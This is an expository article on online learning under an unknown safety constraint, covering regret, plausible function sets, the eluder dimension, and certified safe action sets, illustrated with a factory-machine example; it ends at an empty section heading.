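# Safe sets in learning with an unknown constraint

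## The problem: choosing safely under a constraint one does not know

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies repeated decisions, in which a learner chooses an action, observes the resulting loss, and chooses again. In online learning with an unknown constraint, every action must also stay within some limit, but the learner does not know in advance which actions do. It can learn this only from noisy measurements taken at the actions it plays. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) studied, as one of their cases, how to choose stimulation patterns for electrodes implanted in patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern can hurt the patient. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) had in mind a utility that steers electricity demand and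 must never push the grid past its operating limits. Sridharan and Yoo (2024) give the most general version of the problem in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, allowing any set of actions and a very wide range of constraints.

### One round

Consider a factory machine whose speed dial runs from 0 to 10. Running it faster fills more orders but puts more load on the main bearing, which fails above a certain load. The operator sets the dial each morning but does not know how steeply the load rises with speed.

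In the protocol of Sridharan and Yoo the work lasts T rounds, and the same things happen in each round t:

1. A context x_t arrives. This is information that the learner has before it chooses, such as the weight of the day's material. Some problems have no contexts.
2. The learner picks an action a_t from the set A of available actions, possibly at random. For the operator, the action is a speed.
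3. An outcome y_t comes to light and fixes the loss ℓ(a_t, x_t, y_t), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the round went, safety aside. In the factory, y_t is the day's orders and the loss is the share left unfilled.
4. The learner receives z_t, a noisy reading of the constraint at the action it took.

The constraint function f* assigns a number to every action in every context, and an action is safe when f*(a, x) ≤ 0. For the machine, f* is the load on the bearing minus the load the bearing can withstand. In the simplest case, the reading is z_t = f*(a_t, x_t) + ξ_t, where the noise ξ_t averages zero and is rarely large. The protocol also allows cruder readings. In the 2025 version of their paper, Sridharan and Yoo include a yes-or-no signal whose probability depends on f*, such as a warning lamp that lights more often as the load rises.

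The learner gets far more information about losses than about safety. Once the day's orders are in, the operator can work out the loss each speed would have produced, which is called full information. The sensor gives a reading only at the speed the machine ran. The operator therefore needs to experiment only to learn about f*. Sridharan and Yoo leave for future work the harder case of bandit feedback, in which the learner sees only the loss of the action it took.

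The contexts and outcomes need not follow a pattern, and an adversary may choose them. But the constraint function stays fixed for all T rounds.

### What the learner assumes about the constraint

If the load could change arbitrarily between two speeds, a thousand readings at speed 5 would not help the learner judge speed 6. The learner therefore starts with a function class F, a set of candidate constraint functions, and assumes that it contains f*. This assumption is called realizability. The choice of F reflects prior knowledge, and F may consist of linear functions, neural networks or any other functions that suit the problem.

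Suppose the operator measures load as a fraction of what the bearing can stand, and knows from the manufacturer that load is proportional to speed, with a factor θ between 0.1 and 0.2. Then F consists of the functions θa − 1 for θ in that range. Suppose the true factor, unknown to the operator, is 0.125. The true safe set, meaning all actions with f*(a) ≤ 0, then runs from speed 0 to speed 8. Because the candidates differ only in θ, a load reading at speed 5 also gives information about the load at other speeds.

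A wider class makes realizability more plausible but leaves the learner more candidates to rule out. A narrow class may exclude the true constraint. For example, if the machine has a resonance at speed 6 that doubles the load, no function in the operator's class describes that load, and readings below speed 6 do not reveal the resonance.

### Regret against the best safe action

Safety alone is easy once the operator knows one safe speed, since the machine can run at that speed for ever. What makes the problem hard is that the learner also has to do well. Sridharan and Yoo measure this by regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best action that was safe on every round:

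Regret_T = Σ_t ℓ(a_t, x_t, y_t) − min_a Σ_t ℓ(a, x_t, y_t),

where the sums run over the T rounds and the minimum runs only over actions a with f*(a, x_t) ≤ 0 for every t. The comparison is severe in one respect, because the rival action has the benefit of hindsight and of knowing f*. It is fair in another, because the learner owes nothing to actions that would have broken the bearing.

Suppose orders always exceed what the machine can produce, so the loss at speed a is 1 − a/10. The best safe speed is 8, with a loss of 0.2 per day. An operator who stays at speed 5 loses 0.5 per day, so regret grows by 0.3 per day and reaches 30 after a hundred days. The usual aim is sublinear regret, meaning that Regret_T / T shrinks to zero as T grows, but for this operator it stays at 0.3.

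The 2025 version of the paper compares the learner with the best policy in a known class, rather than with the best single action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each context. Suppose heavy material is safe at speeds up to 6 and light material at speeds up to 9. The best single speed that is safe every day is 6, but a policy can use 6 on heavy days and 9 on light ones. If the class contains that policy, the benchmark is harder to match than the best single speed.

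### Safe on every round, with probability 1 − δ

The learner cannot be certain of its measurements, so it fixes a small risk δ and aims for

P( f*(a_t, x_t) ≤ 0 for all t = 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour prove a guarantee of this form in *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints* (2019). The phrase "for all t" is inside the probability, so δ bounds the chance of any violation during the whole run. With δ = 0.01, if a hundred factories each ran the procedure for a thousand days, one would expect at most one of them ever to overload its bearing.

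A guarantee that holds separately for each round is much weaker than one that covers all rounds together. With a one percent risk every day, a factory should expect up to ten overloads in a thousand days. If the days were independent, its chance of having none would be about 1 in 23,000. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, define safety stage by stage, with a risk δ_t for stage t, but they also consider risks that shrink fast enough for their sum to stay below δ. The chance of any violation is then at most δ, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

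The guarantee applies to the true value f*(a_t, x_t), not the reading, so a sensor may still show an overload when there is none. It also doesn't limit the damage in the fraction δ of runs where it may fail. In those runs, a learner misled by its early readings may violate the constraint once, or on most days afterwards. Setting δ to zero doesn't work when the noise follows a bell curve, because such noise can produce any readings under any constraint function, so a learner that tolerates no risk could never act on what it measured. Sridharan and Yoo prove that safety and their regret bound hold together with probability at least 1 − 3δ, so someone who can accept a three percent risk overall can set δ to one percent.

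Chaudhary and Kalathil point out in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (2021) that a learner who trusts an estimated safe set may still break the constraint, since some estimation error is unavoidable. If the operator's best guess for θ is 0.122 when the true value is 0.125, the estimated limit is just below 8.2, and running there overloads the bearing. The learner therefore needs a margin that covers its estimation error.

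### Why the learner needs a safe place to start

On the first morning the operator has no readings, so unless some speed is already known to be safe, the first setting may be unsafe. The guarantee has to hold whichever function in F is the true one. If every action is unsafe under some candidate, a learner that picks its first action deterministically is certain to violate the constraint when the candidate that makes that action unsafe is true. Randomizing can make a violation less likely in the worst case, but it doesn't remove the risk. Suppose there are ten actions and ten candidate functions, each of which makes a different action unsafe. Whatever distribution the learner draws from, some action has a probability of at least 0.1. If the candidate that makes this action unsafe is true, the learner violates the constraint in the first round with at least that probability, so it cannot achieve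 any δ below 0.1.

Sridharan and Yoo therefore assume an initial safe set A0, a set of actions that the learner knows from the start to be safe. In the version with contexts, each context x has a non-empty set A0(x). Sui and colleagues call theirs a seed set and justify it in the same way, since without any knowledge of the function, one would not know where to begin exploring.

In practice, A0 is often whatever people are already doing. For the flying robots in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), it is the controller setting that already works. Khezeli and Bitar suggest that a clinical trial would start from the best combination of treatments known so far. They also require the safety threshold to be strictly below the reward known to be achievable there, and they interpret the gap as a budget for exploration, since it limits how far the learner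 may stray at first.

A bound on the unknown quantity can also provide a starting set. Amani and colleagues study a linear constraint whose unknown parameter vector has length at most S, a number the learner knows. Any action that satisfies the constraint for every vector of length at most S is safe from the outset. Likewise, in the factory, the load under the worst factor in the class, θ = 0.2, reaches the limit at speed 5. All speeds up to 5 are therefore safe before the first reading, and the operator must find out whether 6, 7 and 8 are safe too.

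A non-empty A0 guarantees only a safe first action. Speed 0 is safe, but the bearing carries no load at that speed whatever θ is, so an operator whose only known safe setting is 0 could take any number of readings there and learn nothing about θ.

### Two problems with the same vocabulary

Much of the literature on constraints in online learning does not require every round to be safe. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang, in *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011), require the constraints to hold only in the long run. In this line of work, the learner must keep the sum of the constraint values small over all rounds, but may violate the limit in individual rounds. Yuan and Lamperski, in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (2018), note that with a plain sum, rounds well within the limit can cancel violations. For example, one day at speed 10 gives f* = 0.25 and one day at speed 6 gives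 −0.25, so the sum is zero even though the bearing is broken.

Yuan and Lamperski remove the cancellation by adding up squared violations without subtracting slack. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) also uses a measure that does not subtract slack. One setting of its first algorithm has regret of order √T and total violation of order T^(1/4). The average violation per round then goes to zero as T grows, but the bound still allows violations. That may be acceptable for a spending target, but not for a bearing that fails at the first violation. The two problems also differ in theory, since Sridharan and Yoo show that much of the difficulty disappears when only average violation matters.

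The other related problem is finding a good safe action after a test phase. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker et al., 2022) studies a learner that may measure any action on its test list, safe or not, and must then name one action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of that action must be within ε of the best safe one, and the action may exceed the constraint by at most ε. The learner aims to use few measurements, and regret is not counted. This model suits a manufacturer that can test spare bearings on a bench.

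One of their examples includes a very unsafe option whose value is nearly the best. Their algorithm rules it out after few trials, but it has to try the option to learn that it is unsafe, because the options in that example are unrelated. The factory operator cannot try unsafe options to rule them out.

Violations during testing can do harm even when the goal is to find a single best action. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, also want the best safe option at the end, but require the learner to stay safe while it searches. Sui and colleagues require the same, because their tests involve patients.

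### Where the problem comes from

In their 2015 work on safe Bayesian optimization, Sui and colleagues developed the idea of certifying actions as safe while optimizing. In their setting, one unknown function is both the reward and the safety measure, and each sampled decision must keep it above a threshold.

Linear versions followed in 2019. Sridharan and Yoo credit *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) with starting this line of work, although the preprint by Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis is about three months older. In that preprint, the learner never observes the constraint value. It observes noisy losses, which also give information about the constraint because the same unknown vector determines both.

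Sridharan and Yoo posted their preprint in March 2024 and published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They replaced the linear function with an arbitrary class F, with separate measurements of the constraint. Work on the linear case has continued. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2025) studied it at the same time in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*. *Safety by Design* (2026) gives a regret bound for a linear problem with contexts, under a constraint that must hold with high probability.

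## From estimation error to a set of plausible constraint functions

A single noisy reading rules out few candidate constraint functions, because an unusual draw of the noise could explain the reading under most of them. To narrow the class F, the learner needs a bound on its total estimation error over many rounds. Sridharan and Yoo take this bound from ordinary regression and use it to define a set of functions that still fit the data. The formulas below omit the context x. In a problem with contexts, the pair (a, x) replaces the action a.

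### A bound on the prediction error

An online regression oracle is a procedure that predicts the constraint value at each action from the readings of earlier rounds. In round s it receives the action a_s and outputs a prediction ẑ_s. It then receives the reading z_s, which it can use in later predictions. Sridharan and Yoo assume that for any sequence of actions, even one that an adversary picks,

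Σ_{s=1}^{T} (ẑ_s − f*(a_s))² ≤ Reg, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Reg is a number the learner knows in advance. The name is short for regret, but here Reg bounds the estimation error and is unrelated to the losses.

The learner never observes the values f*(a_s), so it is not obvious that any procedure can keep this sum small. Regression procedures usually come with a different guarantee: their total squared error against the noisy readings exceeds that of any function in F by at most some amount B. Because F contains f*, the guarantee covers f* too. With z_s = f*(a_s) + ξ_s, multiplying out the squares gives

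(ẑ_s − z_s)² − (f*(a_s) − z_s)² = (ẑ_s − f*(a_s))² − 2ξ_s(ẑ_s − f*(a_s)).

Over all rounds the left side adds up to at most B, so

Σ (ẑ_s − f*(a_s))² ≤ B + 2 Σ ξ_s(ẑ_s − f*(a_s)).

The procedure chooses ẑ_s before the noise ξ_s occurs, so each noise term averages zero, and with high probability the terms mostly cancel. Sridharan and Yoo state this as a lemma, adapted from earlier work, where Reg is a constant times B plus a term of order log(log(T)/δ), which hardly grows with T. The lemma also covers yes-or-no signals such as the warning lamp, with logistic regression in place of least squares.

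For a finite class, Reg is of order log|F|, so doubling the number of candidates adds only a constant. For linear functions with d unknown parameters, it is of order d log T. The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster, a variant of ridge regression, achieves this rate.

In both cases the average squared error per round goes to zero as T grows, but individual predictions may still be far off. For example, if Reg is 10, the bound allows ten rounds with an error of 1 each.

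### The functions that remain plausible

Before the first round, the learner can already discard every function that calls a known safe action unsafe. The functions that are left form

F0 = {f in F : f(a) ≤ 0 for every a in A0}.

In the factory example, the operator derived the safe speeds 0 to 5 from the class itself, so this step removes nothing. If the operator also knew from past practice that speed 6 is safe, this step would remove every factor θ above 1/6.

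At the start of round t, the learner compares each function in F0 with the oracle's past predictions and keeps those that are close to them overall:

F_t = {f in F0 : Σ_{s<t} (f(a_s) − ẑ_s)² ≤ Reg}.

This is the plausible set, also called the version space. The comparison uses the predictions rather than the readings because noise in the readings would add roughly the same amount to the sum in every round. Even f* would then exceed a fixed limit after enough rounds.

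The true constraint function stays in the plausible set on every round at once, and the proof takes two lines:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, Σ_{s=1}^{T} (f*(a_s) − ẑ_s)² ≤ Reg. No term is negative, so for every t the sum over the rounds before t is also at most Reg.
2. The actions in A0 are safe, so f* belongs to F0, and therefore to F_t for every t.

The risk δ applies to the whole run, so the learner does not need to divide it among the rounds. This later allows the learner to certify an action that is safe under every plausible function.

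Plausible sets can only shrink, because each round adds a non-negative term to every function's sum while the limit stays the same. Once a function's sum exceeds the limit, the function is excluded from all later sets.

Any two functions in the plausible set must also be close to each other at the past actions. Since (u + v)² ≤ 2u² + 2v² for any numbers u and v,

Σ_{s<t} (f(a_s) − f′(a_s))² ≤ 2 Σ_{s<t} (f(a_s) − ẑ_s)² + 2 Σ_{s<t} (f′(a_s) − ẑ_s)² ≤ 4·Reg.

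### Width

The width of the plausible set at an action a is the largest disagreement there between two of its members:

Δ_t(a) = sup { f(a) − f′(a) : f, f′ in F_t }.

If f* is in the plausible set, the value of every plausible function at a is within the width Δ_t(a) of the true value. The width also indicates how much the learner can find out by choosing a. Sridharan and Yoo note that when the width is small, all plausible functions have similar values at a, so an observation there does little to distinguish them.

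In the factory, the width at speed a is a times the spread of the plausible factors θ. On the first morning θ may be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, so the width is 0.5 at speed 5 and 0.8 at speed 8. Suppose Reg is 4 and the operator runs the machine at speed 5 for 1,600 days. For any two plausible factors θ and θ′, the inequality above gives 1,600 · 25(θ − θ′)² ≤ 16, so they differ by at most 0.02. The width is then at most 0.1 at speed 5 and at most 0.16 at speed 8, even though the machine has never run at speed 8.

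### The eluder dimension

The factory calculation relied on repeated readings at one speed. A learner that keeps changing its action might repeatedly find that the plausible functions disagree about its latest choice. The eluder dimension measures how often this can happen for a given function class.

Russo and Van Roy introduced the measure in 2013 to analyse bandit algorithms. In the form that Velegkas, Yang and Karbasi (2022), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, give, the definition has three parts:

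- An action a is ε-dependent on a sequence a_1, …, a_n if every two functions f, f′ in F with √(Σ_i (f(a_i) − f′(a_i))²) ≤ ε also satisfy |f(a) − f′(a)| ≤ ε.
- An action is ε-independent of the sequence if it is not ε-dependent on it. Some two functions then nearly agree on the whole sequence and still differ by more than ε at a.
- The eluder dimension E(F, ε) is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-independent of the actions before it.

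In the factory one can compute it by hand. Two candidates with factors θ and θ′ differ by |θ − θ′|·a at speed a. They can nearly agree on the earlier speeds and differ at a new one only if the square of the new speed exceeds the sum of the squares of the earlier speeds. Each new speed in the sequence therefore more than doubles that sum. Because the factors differ by at most 0.1, the first speed must exceed 10ε, so the sum starts above 100ε². Before the last speed is added, the sum must still be below 100, since the dial ends at 10. A sequence of length k therefore satisfies 2^(k−2)·ε² < 1, which means

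k < 2 + 2 log₂(1/ε).

For ε = 0.1 this allows at most eight speeds, and the sequence 1.1, 1.2, 1.7, 2.4, 3.4, 4.8, 6.8, 9.6 has exactly eight.

With d unknown parameters in place of one, the eluder dimension is of order d log(1/ε). *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) contains an explicit version, whose proof follows Russo and Van Roy. In *A Free Lunch from the Noise*, the bound is

(3d·e/(e − 1)) · log(3 + 12W²B²/ε²) + 1,

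where W limits the length of the parameter vector and B, here, the length of the vector that describes the action. For the factory, with d = 1, W = 0.2, B = 10 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 41, compared with the exact value of 8. The general constants are loose, but the growth with log(1/ε) is the same.

For a finite class, Sridharan and Yoo state the bound E(F, ε) ≤ |F| − 1, which needs a correction. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, prove this bound for a variant of the definition in which one of the two functions is always f*. When both functions may vary, as in Sridharan and Yoo's definition, the bound is |F|(|F| − 1)/2, and some classes reach it. Once a pair of functions differs by more than ε at one action in the sequence, it no longer agrees to within ε on the actions so far, so each pair can account for only one action. With ten candidates,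 the corrected bound is 45 rather than 9. The arguments below hold with either bound. The eluder dimension also never exceeds the number of actions, since no action can appear twice in the sequence.

### Counting the rounds with large width

The counting lemma limits how often the learner can play an action at which the plausible functions still disagree by more than ε. Over the whole run,

number of rounds with Δ_t(a_t) > ε ≤ (4·Reg/ε² + 1) · E(F0, ε).

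Sridharan and Yoo adapt a result of Russo and Van Roy. The proof first shows that an action with large width can depend on only a few separate groups of earlier actions. It then shows that in a long list of such actions, at least one would have to depend on many groups, so the list cannot be long.

1. Suppose the width at a_t exceeds ε. Then two plausible functions f and f′ differ by more than ε there. If a_t is ε-dependent on some group of earlier actions, f and f′ cannot nearly agree on that group, so their squared differences over it add up to more than ε².
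2. If a_t is ε-dependent on N groups that have no rounds in common, the squared differences over all past rounds add up to more than Nε². They also add up to at most 4·Reg, because both functions are plausible. Hence N < 4·Reg/ε².
3. Now list the actions of all rounds with large width, and let k be the length of the list. Write E for E(F0, ε) and let N be the largest whole number below k/E. Set up N bins and put one of the first N actions into each. Take the remaining actions in order. If an action is ε-independent of the contents of some bin, add it to that bin. If it is ε-dependent on every bin, stop.
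4. Each bin contains a sequence in which every action is ε-independent of those before it, so it holds at most E actions. Together the bins hold at most N·E actions, which is less than k. The procedure must therefore stop at some action, and that action is ε-dependent on N separate groups.
5. By step 2, N < 4·Reg/ε². By the choice of N, k/E − 1 ≤ N. Together these give k ≤ (4·Reg/ε² + 1)·E.

If k is so small that N is zero, the bound holds without the bins. The proof in the 2024 preprint has 20·Reg where the statement has 4·Reg, and the 2025 version uses 4·Reg throughout.

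If Reg = 10, E = 5 and ε = 0.1, then 4·Reg/ε² is 4,000 and the bound is 4,001 · 5 = 20,005 rounds. In a run of a million rounds, the plausible functions therefore disagree by more than 0.1 at the played action in at most about 2% of rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the bound exceeds the number of rounds and gives no information. Halving ε roughly quadruples the bound, as is usual when readings are noisy.

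The lemma allows these rounds to occur late in the run. If the learner plays a familiar action for half a million rounds and then switches to a new one, the width at the played action may become large again.

The proof also uses only the closeness of every plausible function to the predictions, not f* itself, so the count holds even if the predictions are wrong. The remaining functions may then come to agree on a false value, so small width is evidence of accuracy only while the oracle's error bound holds.

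### Adding up the widths

A learner usually cares about how large its uncertainty is over the whole run, and not only about how often it crosses one level. For this, Sridharan and Yoo prove that for every α > 0,

Σ_{t=1}^{T} Δ_t(a_t) ≤ αT + 20·Reg·E(F0, α)/α.

Rounds with width at most α contribute at most αT in total. The proof groups the remaining rounds into bands by width, from α to 2α, from 2α to 4α, and so on. All functions have values between −1 and 1, so no width exceeds 2 and finitely many bands are enough.

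In the band from 2^i·α to 2^(i+1)·α, the counting lemma allows at most (4·Reg/(4^i·α²) + 1)·E(F0, 2^i·α) rounds. The eluder dimension does not increase when the accuracy becomes coarser, so E(F0, α) can replace the last factor. If Reg is at least 1, the added 1 is no larger than Reg/(4^i·α²), because 2^i·α is at most 1. The band then has at most 5·Reg·E(F0, α)/(4^i·α²) rounds, each with width at most 2^(i+1)·α. Its total is at most

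10·Reg·E(F0, α)/(2^i·α).

Summing over i = 0, 1, 2, … gives twice the first term, or 20·Reg·E(F0, α)/α. Sridharan and Yoo justify absorbing the added 1 by noting that T is larger than 1, but this step requires Reg ≥ 1. We can assume this without loss of generality, since a learner with a smaller Reg can use 1 in its place.

A small α makes αT small and the other term large. If E stays the same at all accuracies, the two terms are equal at α = √(20·Reg·E/T), and the bound becomes 2√(20·Reg·E·T). With Reg = 10 and E = 5, the total width over a million rounds is at most about 63,000, or 0.063 per round. Over a hundred million rounds, the average is at most about 0.0063. For linear functions with d parameters, Reg and E grow only logarithmically with T, and the total width is of order d√T log T.

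The bound also covers a learner that picks its actions at random. It holds for every sequence of actions the learner might draw, so it holds on average over the draws.

### Actions the learner does not play

Both bounds concern Δ_t(a_t), the width at the action the learner plays in round t. Neither limits the width at any other action.

The operator who learns nothing from readings at speed 0 is an extreme case. Sridharan and Yoo give a version with constraint functions of the form f·a, where f is an unknown vector of length at most 1 and only a = 0 is known to be safe. The learner therefore plays a = 0 in every round, where the width is zero and both bounds hold trivially, while the width at an action of length 1 stays at 2. The class is linear and its eluder dimension is only of order d log(1/ε), so the difficulty does not come from a complicated function class.

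More informative readings can leave the same gap. Suppose the operator allows for a resonance and models the load minus the limit as θa + ρ·max(a − 6, 0) − 1, with ρ anywhere from 0 to 0.1. Readings at speed 5 narrow down θ but give no information about ρ. After any number of days at speed 5, functions with the true θ and any ρ in this range remain plausible, so the width at speed 8 is at least 0.2. The function class is the only difference from the original one-parameter case, where the same readings made the width at speed 8 as small as the operator liked.

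A learner could reduce the width at an action by playing it repeatedly, but under a safety constraint it must first certify that the action is safe.

### Neural networks and other rich classes

The eluder dimension of linear functions is small enough to make the counting lemma useful. It also stays bounded for polynomials of limited degree, as Velegkas and colleagues note, and for many generalized linear functions, which apply a fixed increasing curve to a linear score. The known bound for generalized linear functions requires the slope of the curve to stay above some positive number. For the smooth function classes behind Gaussian-process methods, such as those of Sui and colleagues, the eluder dimension is equivalent to the information gain, which is roughly the most that a given number of readings can reduce uncertainty about the function. Li and colleagues attribute this equivalence to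 Huang and co-authors.

A class can have a small eluder dimension without being linear or closely related to a linear class. Li and colleagues construct classes of eluder dimension d that can be written as generalized linear functions only with a number of parameters exponential in d, whichever increasing curve is used.

The results for neural networks are much less favourable. Neural networks are usually built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. With a suitable offset, one such unit is zero everywhere except in a small region around one direction. A learner with readings everywhere else still cannot tell whether the function rises there. The number of such regions that fit side by side grows exponentially with the number of inputs d. Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), where R limits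 the size of the weights, and Dong and co-authors found an exponential lower bound at about the same time. With R = 4, ε = 0.1 and 20 inputs, Li and colleagues' bound is ten billion. If Reg is 10, the counting lemma then gives no information in any run shorter than 40 trillion rounds.

Sridharan and Yoo's method can therefore use neural networks as a function class, but their counting lemma gives no practical assurance for general networks. Learning may still be possible in some of these cases, because the eluder dimension describes the worst sequence of actions, which a particular problem may never produce. Li and colleagues cite several works in which bounds based on the eluder dimension were far too loose.

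*Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) studies generalized linear functions whose curve is the S-shaped sigmoid, with scores of size up to S. At very negative scores the curve is almost flat, so readings there reveal little about the parameters, while the same parameters may matter a great deal at other actions. The paper measures the eluder dimension on the excess loss, which is how much worse a function predicts than the true one, and shows that even with this one smooth curve the dimension can grow exponentially with S. The lower bound contains the factor exp(b/4300), where b is the smaller of S (rounded down) and d − 1. When S equals d − 1, the bound stays below 1 until both reach about 6,000. The bound therefore establishes how the dimension scales, but not that it is large in problems of ordinary size.

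Their remedy is to localise the measure by counting only sequences at fine accuracies, where the functions considered are already close to the true one. The localised dimension is of order d log(1/ε), with S appearing only inside the logarithm. In their regret bound for bandits, the exponential factor in S moves from the leading term to terms that don't grow with the square root of the number of rounds. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) objects that this leaves an opaque lower-order term, and proposes a "locally sensitive" eluder dimension that includes the slope of the curve in its definition. Both works concern regret without a safety constraint. A safe learner may not be able to rely on localisation in the same way, because it has to avoid violations from the first round, when its plausible set still contains functions far from f*.

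The star number is an older alternative to the eluder dimension. In Li and colleagues' variant, where one of the two functions is always f*, the eluder dimension requires functions that nearly agree with f* on all earlier actions and differ from it at the next. The star number requires near-agreement on all other actions in the list, including later ones. This is harder to satisfy, so the star number is never larger. Sridharan and Yoo suggest in their preprint that the star number might replace the eluder dimension, though they still expect to need some measure of the complexity of F.

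The eluder dimension of a class can be much larger than its star number. Suppose a dial has n speeds and each candidate function is 0 below some speed and 1 from that speed on. If we go through the speeds from lowest to highest, the function may first equal 1 at any of them, so the eluder dimension is n. The star number is at most 2, because a function that jumps to 1 at one speed stays at 1 for all higher speeds.

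This gap matters for the counting lemma. Suppose f* is the function that never jumps, the oracle always predicts 0, and the learner plays the speeds in increasing order. At each new speed, a function that jumps exactly there still fits every earlier prediction, so the width is 1 in all n rounds. With Reg = 1 and ε = 0.5, replacing E with the star number would allow at most 34 such rounds, but a dial with a thousand speeds has a thousand. The star number can therefore help only if the argument restricts the order of play. For yes-or-no functions, Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension is finite exactly when both the star number and the threshold dimension are finite. The threshold dimension is the length of the longest list of actions on which the class behaves like this dial.

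The star number does not help with general neural networks either. In the ReLU example, each function rises in its own region and is zero in all the others, so the star number has the same exponential lower bound as the eluder dimension.

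## Certifying an action: what every plausible function agrees on

At the start of round t, the learner has a plausible set F_t that contains the true constraint function f* with high probability. The learner does not know which function in F_t is f*, but an action that is safe under all of them is safe whichever one is f*.

### The certified set and the possible set

Sridharan and Yoo derive two sets of actions from the plausible set:

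P_t = {a in A : max f(a) ≤ 0 over all f in F_t},

O_t = {a in A : min f(a) ≤ 0 over all f in F_t}.

The certified set P_t contains the actions that are safe under every plausible function. The possible set O_t contains the actions that are safe under at least one. Sridharan and Yoo call them the pessimistic and optimistic sets.

A smaller machine than the one in the earlier example has a speed dial from 0 to 3. Its load, as a fraction of the bearing's limit, is θ times the speed a, so the constraint function is θa − 1. The operator knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1. Even if θ is 1, the load stays within the limit up to speed 1, so the initial safe set A0 runs from 0 to 1. The true value of θ is 0.5, so all speeds up to 2 are safe.

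Suppose Reg, the bound on the total squared prediction error, is 4. The operator runs the machine at speed 1 for 400 days, and the oracle's prediction each day matches θ = 0.5. A factor θ then remains plausible if 400(θ − 0.5)² ≤ 4, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Speed a belongs to the certified set if 0.6a ≤ 1 and to the possible set if 0.4a ≤ 1. After 10,000 such days, the plausible factors range from 0.48 to 0.52.

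| Plausible factors θ | Certified set | True safe set | Possible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (no readings yet) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 (±0.1) | 0 to 1.67 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 0.48 to 0.52 (±0.02) | 0 to 1.92 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2.08 |

After 400 days, the operator knows that speeds up to 1.67 are safe and that speeds above 2.5 are not. The speeds in between are undecided. Those up to 2 are safe, but the operator cannot yet tell them from the unsafe ones between 2 and 2.5.

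The certified set depends only on the largest plausible factor. If the plausible factors ran from 0.5 to 0.7, the operator would know θ just as precisely but could certify speeds only up to 1.43. If they ran from 0.3 to 0.5, the certified set would already equal the true safe set.

### Why certified actions are safe

If f* belongs to F_t, then

P_t ⊆ {a : f*(a) ≤ 0} ⊆ O_t.

The proof has one step for each inclusion:

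1. If a is in P_t, then f*(a) is at most the maximum of f(a) over F_t, which is at most 0. So a is safe.
2. If a is safe, then the minimum of f(a) over F_t is at most f*(a), which is at most 0. So a is in O_t.

The proof uses only the fact that f* is in the set, so in the 2025 version Sridharan and Yoo state the result for any set of functions that contains f*. In *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback*, Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2024) prove the same two inclusions without a list of candidate functions. They assume limits on how sharply the constraint function curves, and combine these limits with an estimate of its slope at one point to get upper and lower bounds on its value at other points. The learner certifies the actions where the upper bound is at most 0.

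The second inclusion means that the best safe action is in O_t in every round, so a learner whose losses match those of the best action in O_t also matches the best safe one. But O_t may contain unsafe actions, so the learner must convert its choice into one from P_t before it acts.

The certified set is never empty, because every function in F_t satisfies the constraint on A0. But if F_t were empty, every action would meet the condition for P_t, because there would be no function to violate it. This cannot happen while f* is in F_t, so an empty F_t means an assumption has failed, and the learner should fall back on A0.

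### No larger set is certifiable from the plausible set alone

Speed 1.8 is safe, but the operator with plausible factors from 0.4 to 0.6 cannot certify it, because a factor of 0.6 would put the load at 1.08 times the limit. A different rule based only on F_t would not help. Suppose such a rule returns only actions that are safe whichever member of F_t is the true constraint. It cannot return an action a outside P_t, because some plausible f has f(a) > 0, and that f could be the true constraint.

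By the same argument, O_t is the smallest set that is sure to contain every safe action. Each of its members is safe under some plausible function, so leaving one out might exclude a safe action.

The certified set is the largest possible for a given F_t, but a better error bound or more prior knowledge can enlarge it. If the operator could prove an error bound of 1 instead of 4, the same 400 predictions would put θ between 0.45 and 0.55, and the certified set would extend to 1.82. A guarantee from the manufacturer that θ is at most 0.55 would also extend the set to 1.82.

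All functions in the plausible set also count equally, however well they fit, so one that barely meets the error bound can block an action just as the best-fitting one can. To discount poorly fitting functions, the learner would need a separate proof that f* is unlikely to be among them.

### How far from safe an undecided action can be

The width Δ_t(a), the largest disagreement between two plausible functions at a, limits how unsafe an action in the possible set can be. If a is in O_t, some plausible f has f(a) ≤ 0. No plausible function, including the true function f*, exceeds f at a by more than the width, so f*(a) ≤ Δ_t(a). At speed 2.5, with plausible factors from 0.4 to 0.6, the true value is 0.25, below the width of 0.5.

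Similarly, an action that is safe by at least the width is always in the certified set, because if f*(a) ≤ −Δ_t(a), then every plausible function is at most 0 at a. In the example, this condition holds for speeds up to 1.43. The certified set is larger because the true factor lies in the middle of the plausible range, so no plausible function exceeds f* by the full width.

The first of these bounds shows why the problem is easier when only average violation matters. A learner can then play directly from O_t, without the certified set, and exceed the limit in each round by at most the width at its action. Its total violation is at most the sum of these widths, which the eluder dimension bounds.

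### One event for all actions and all rounds

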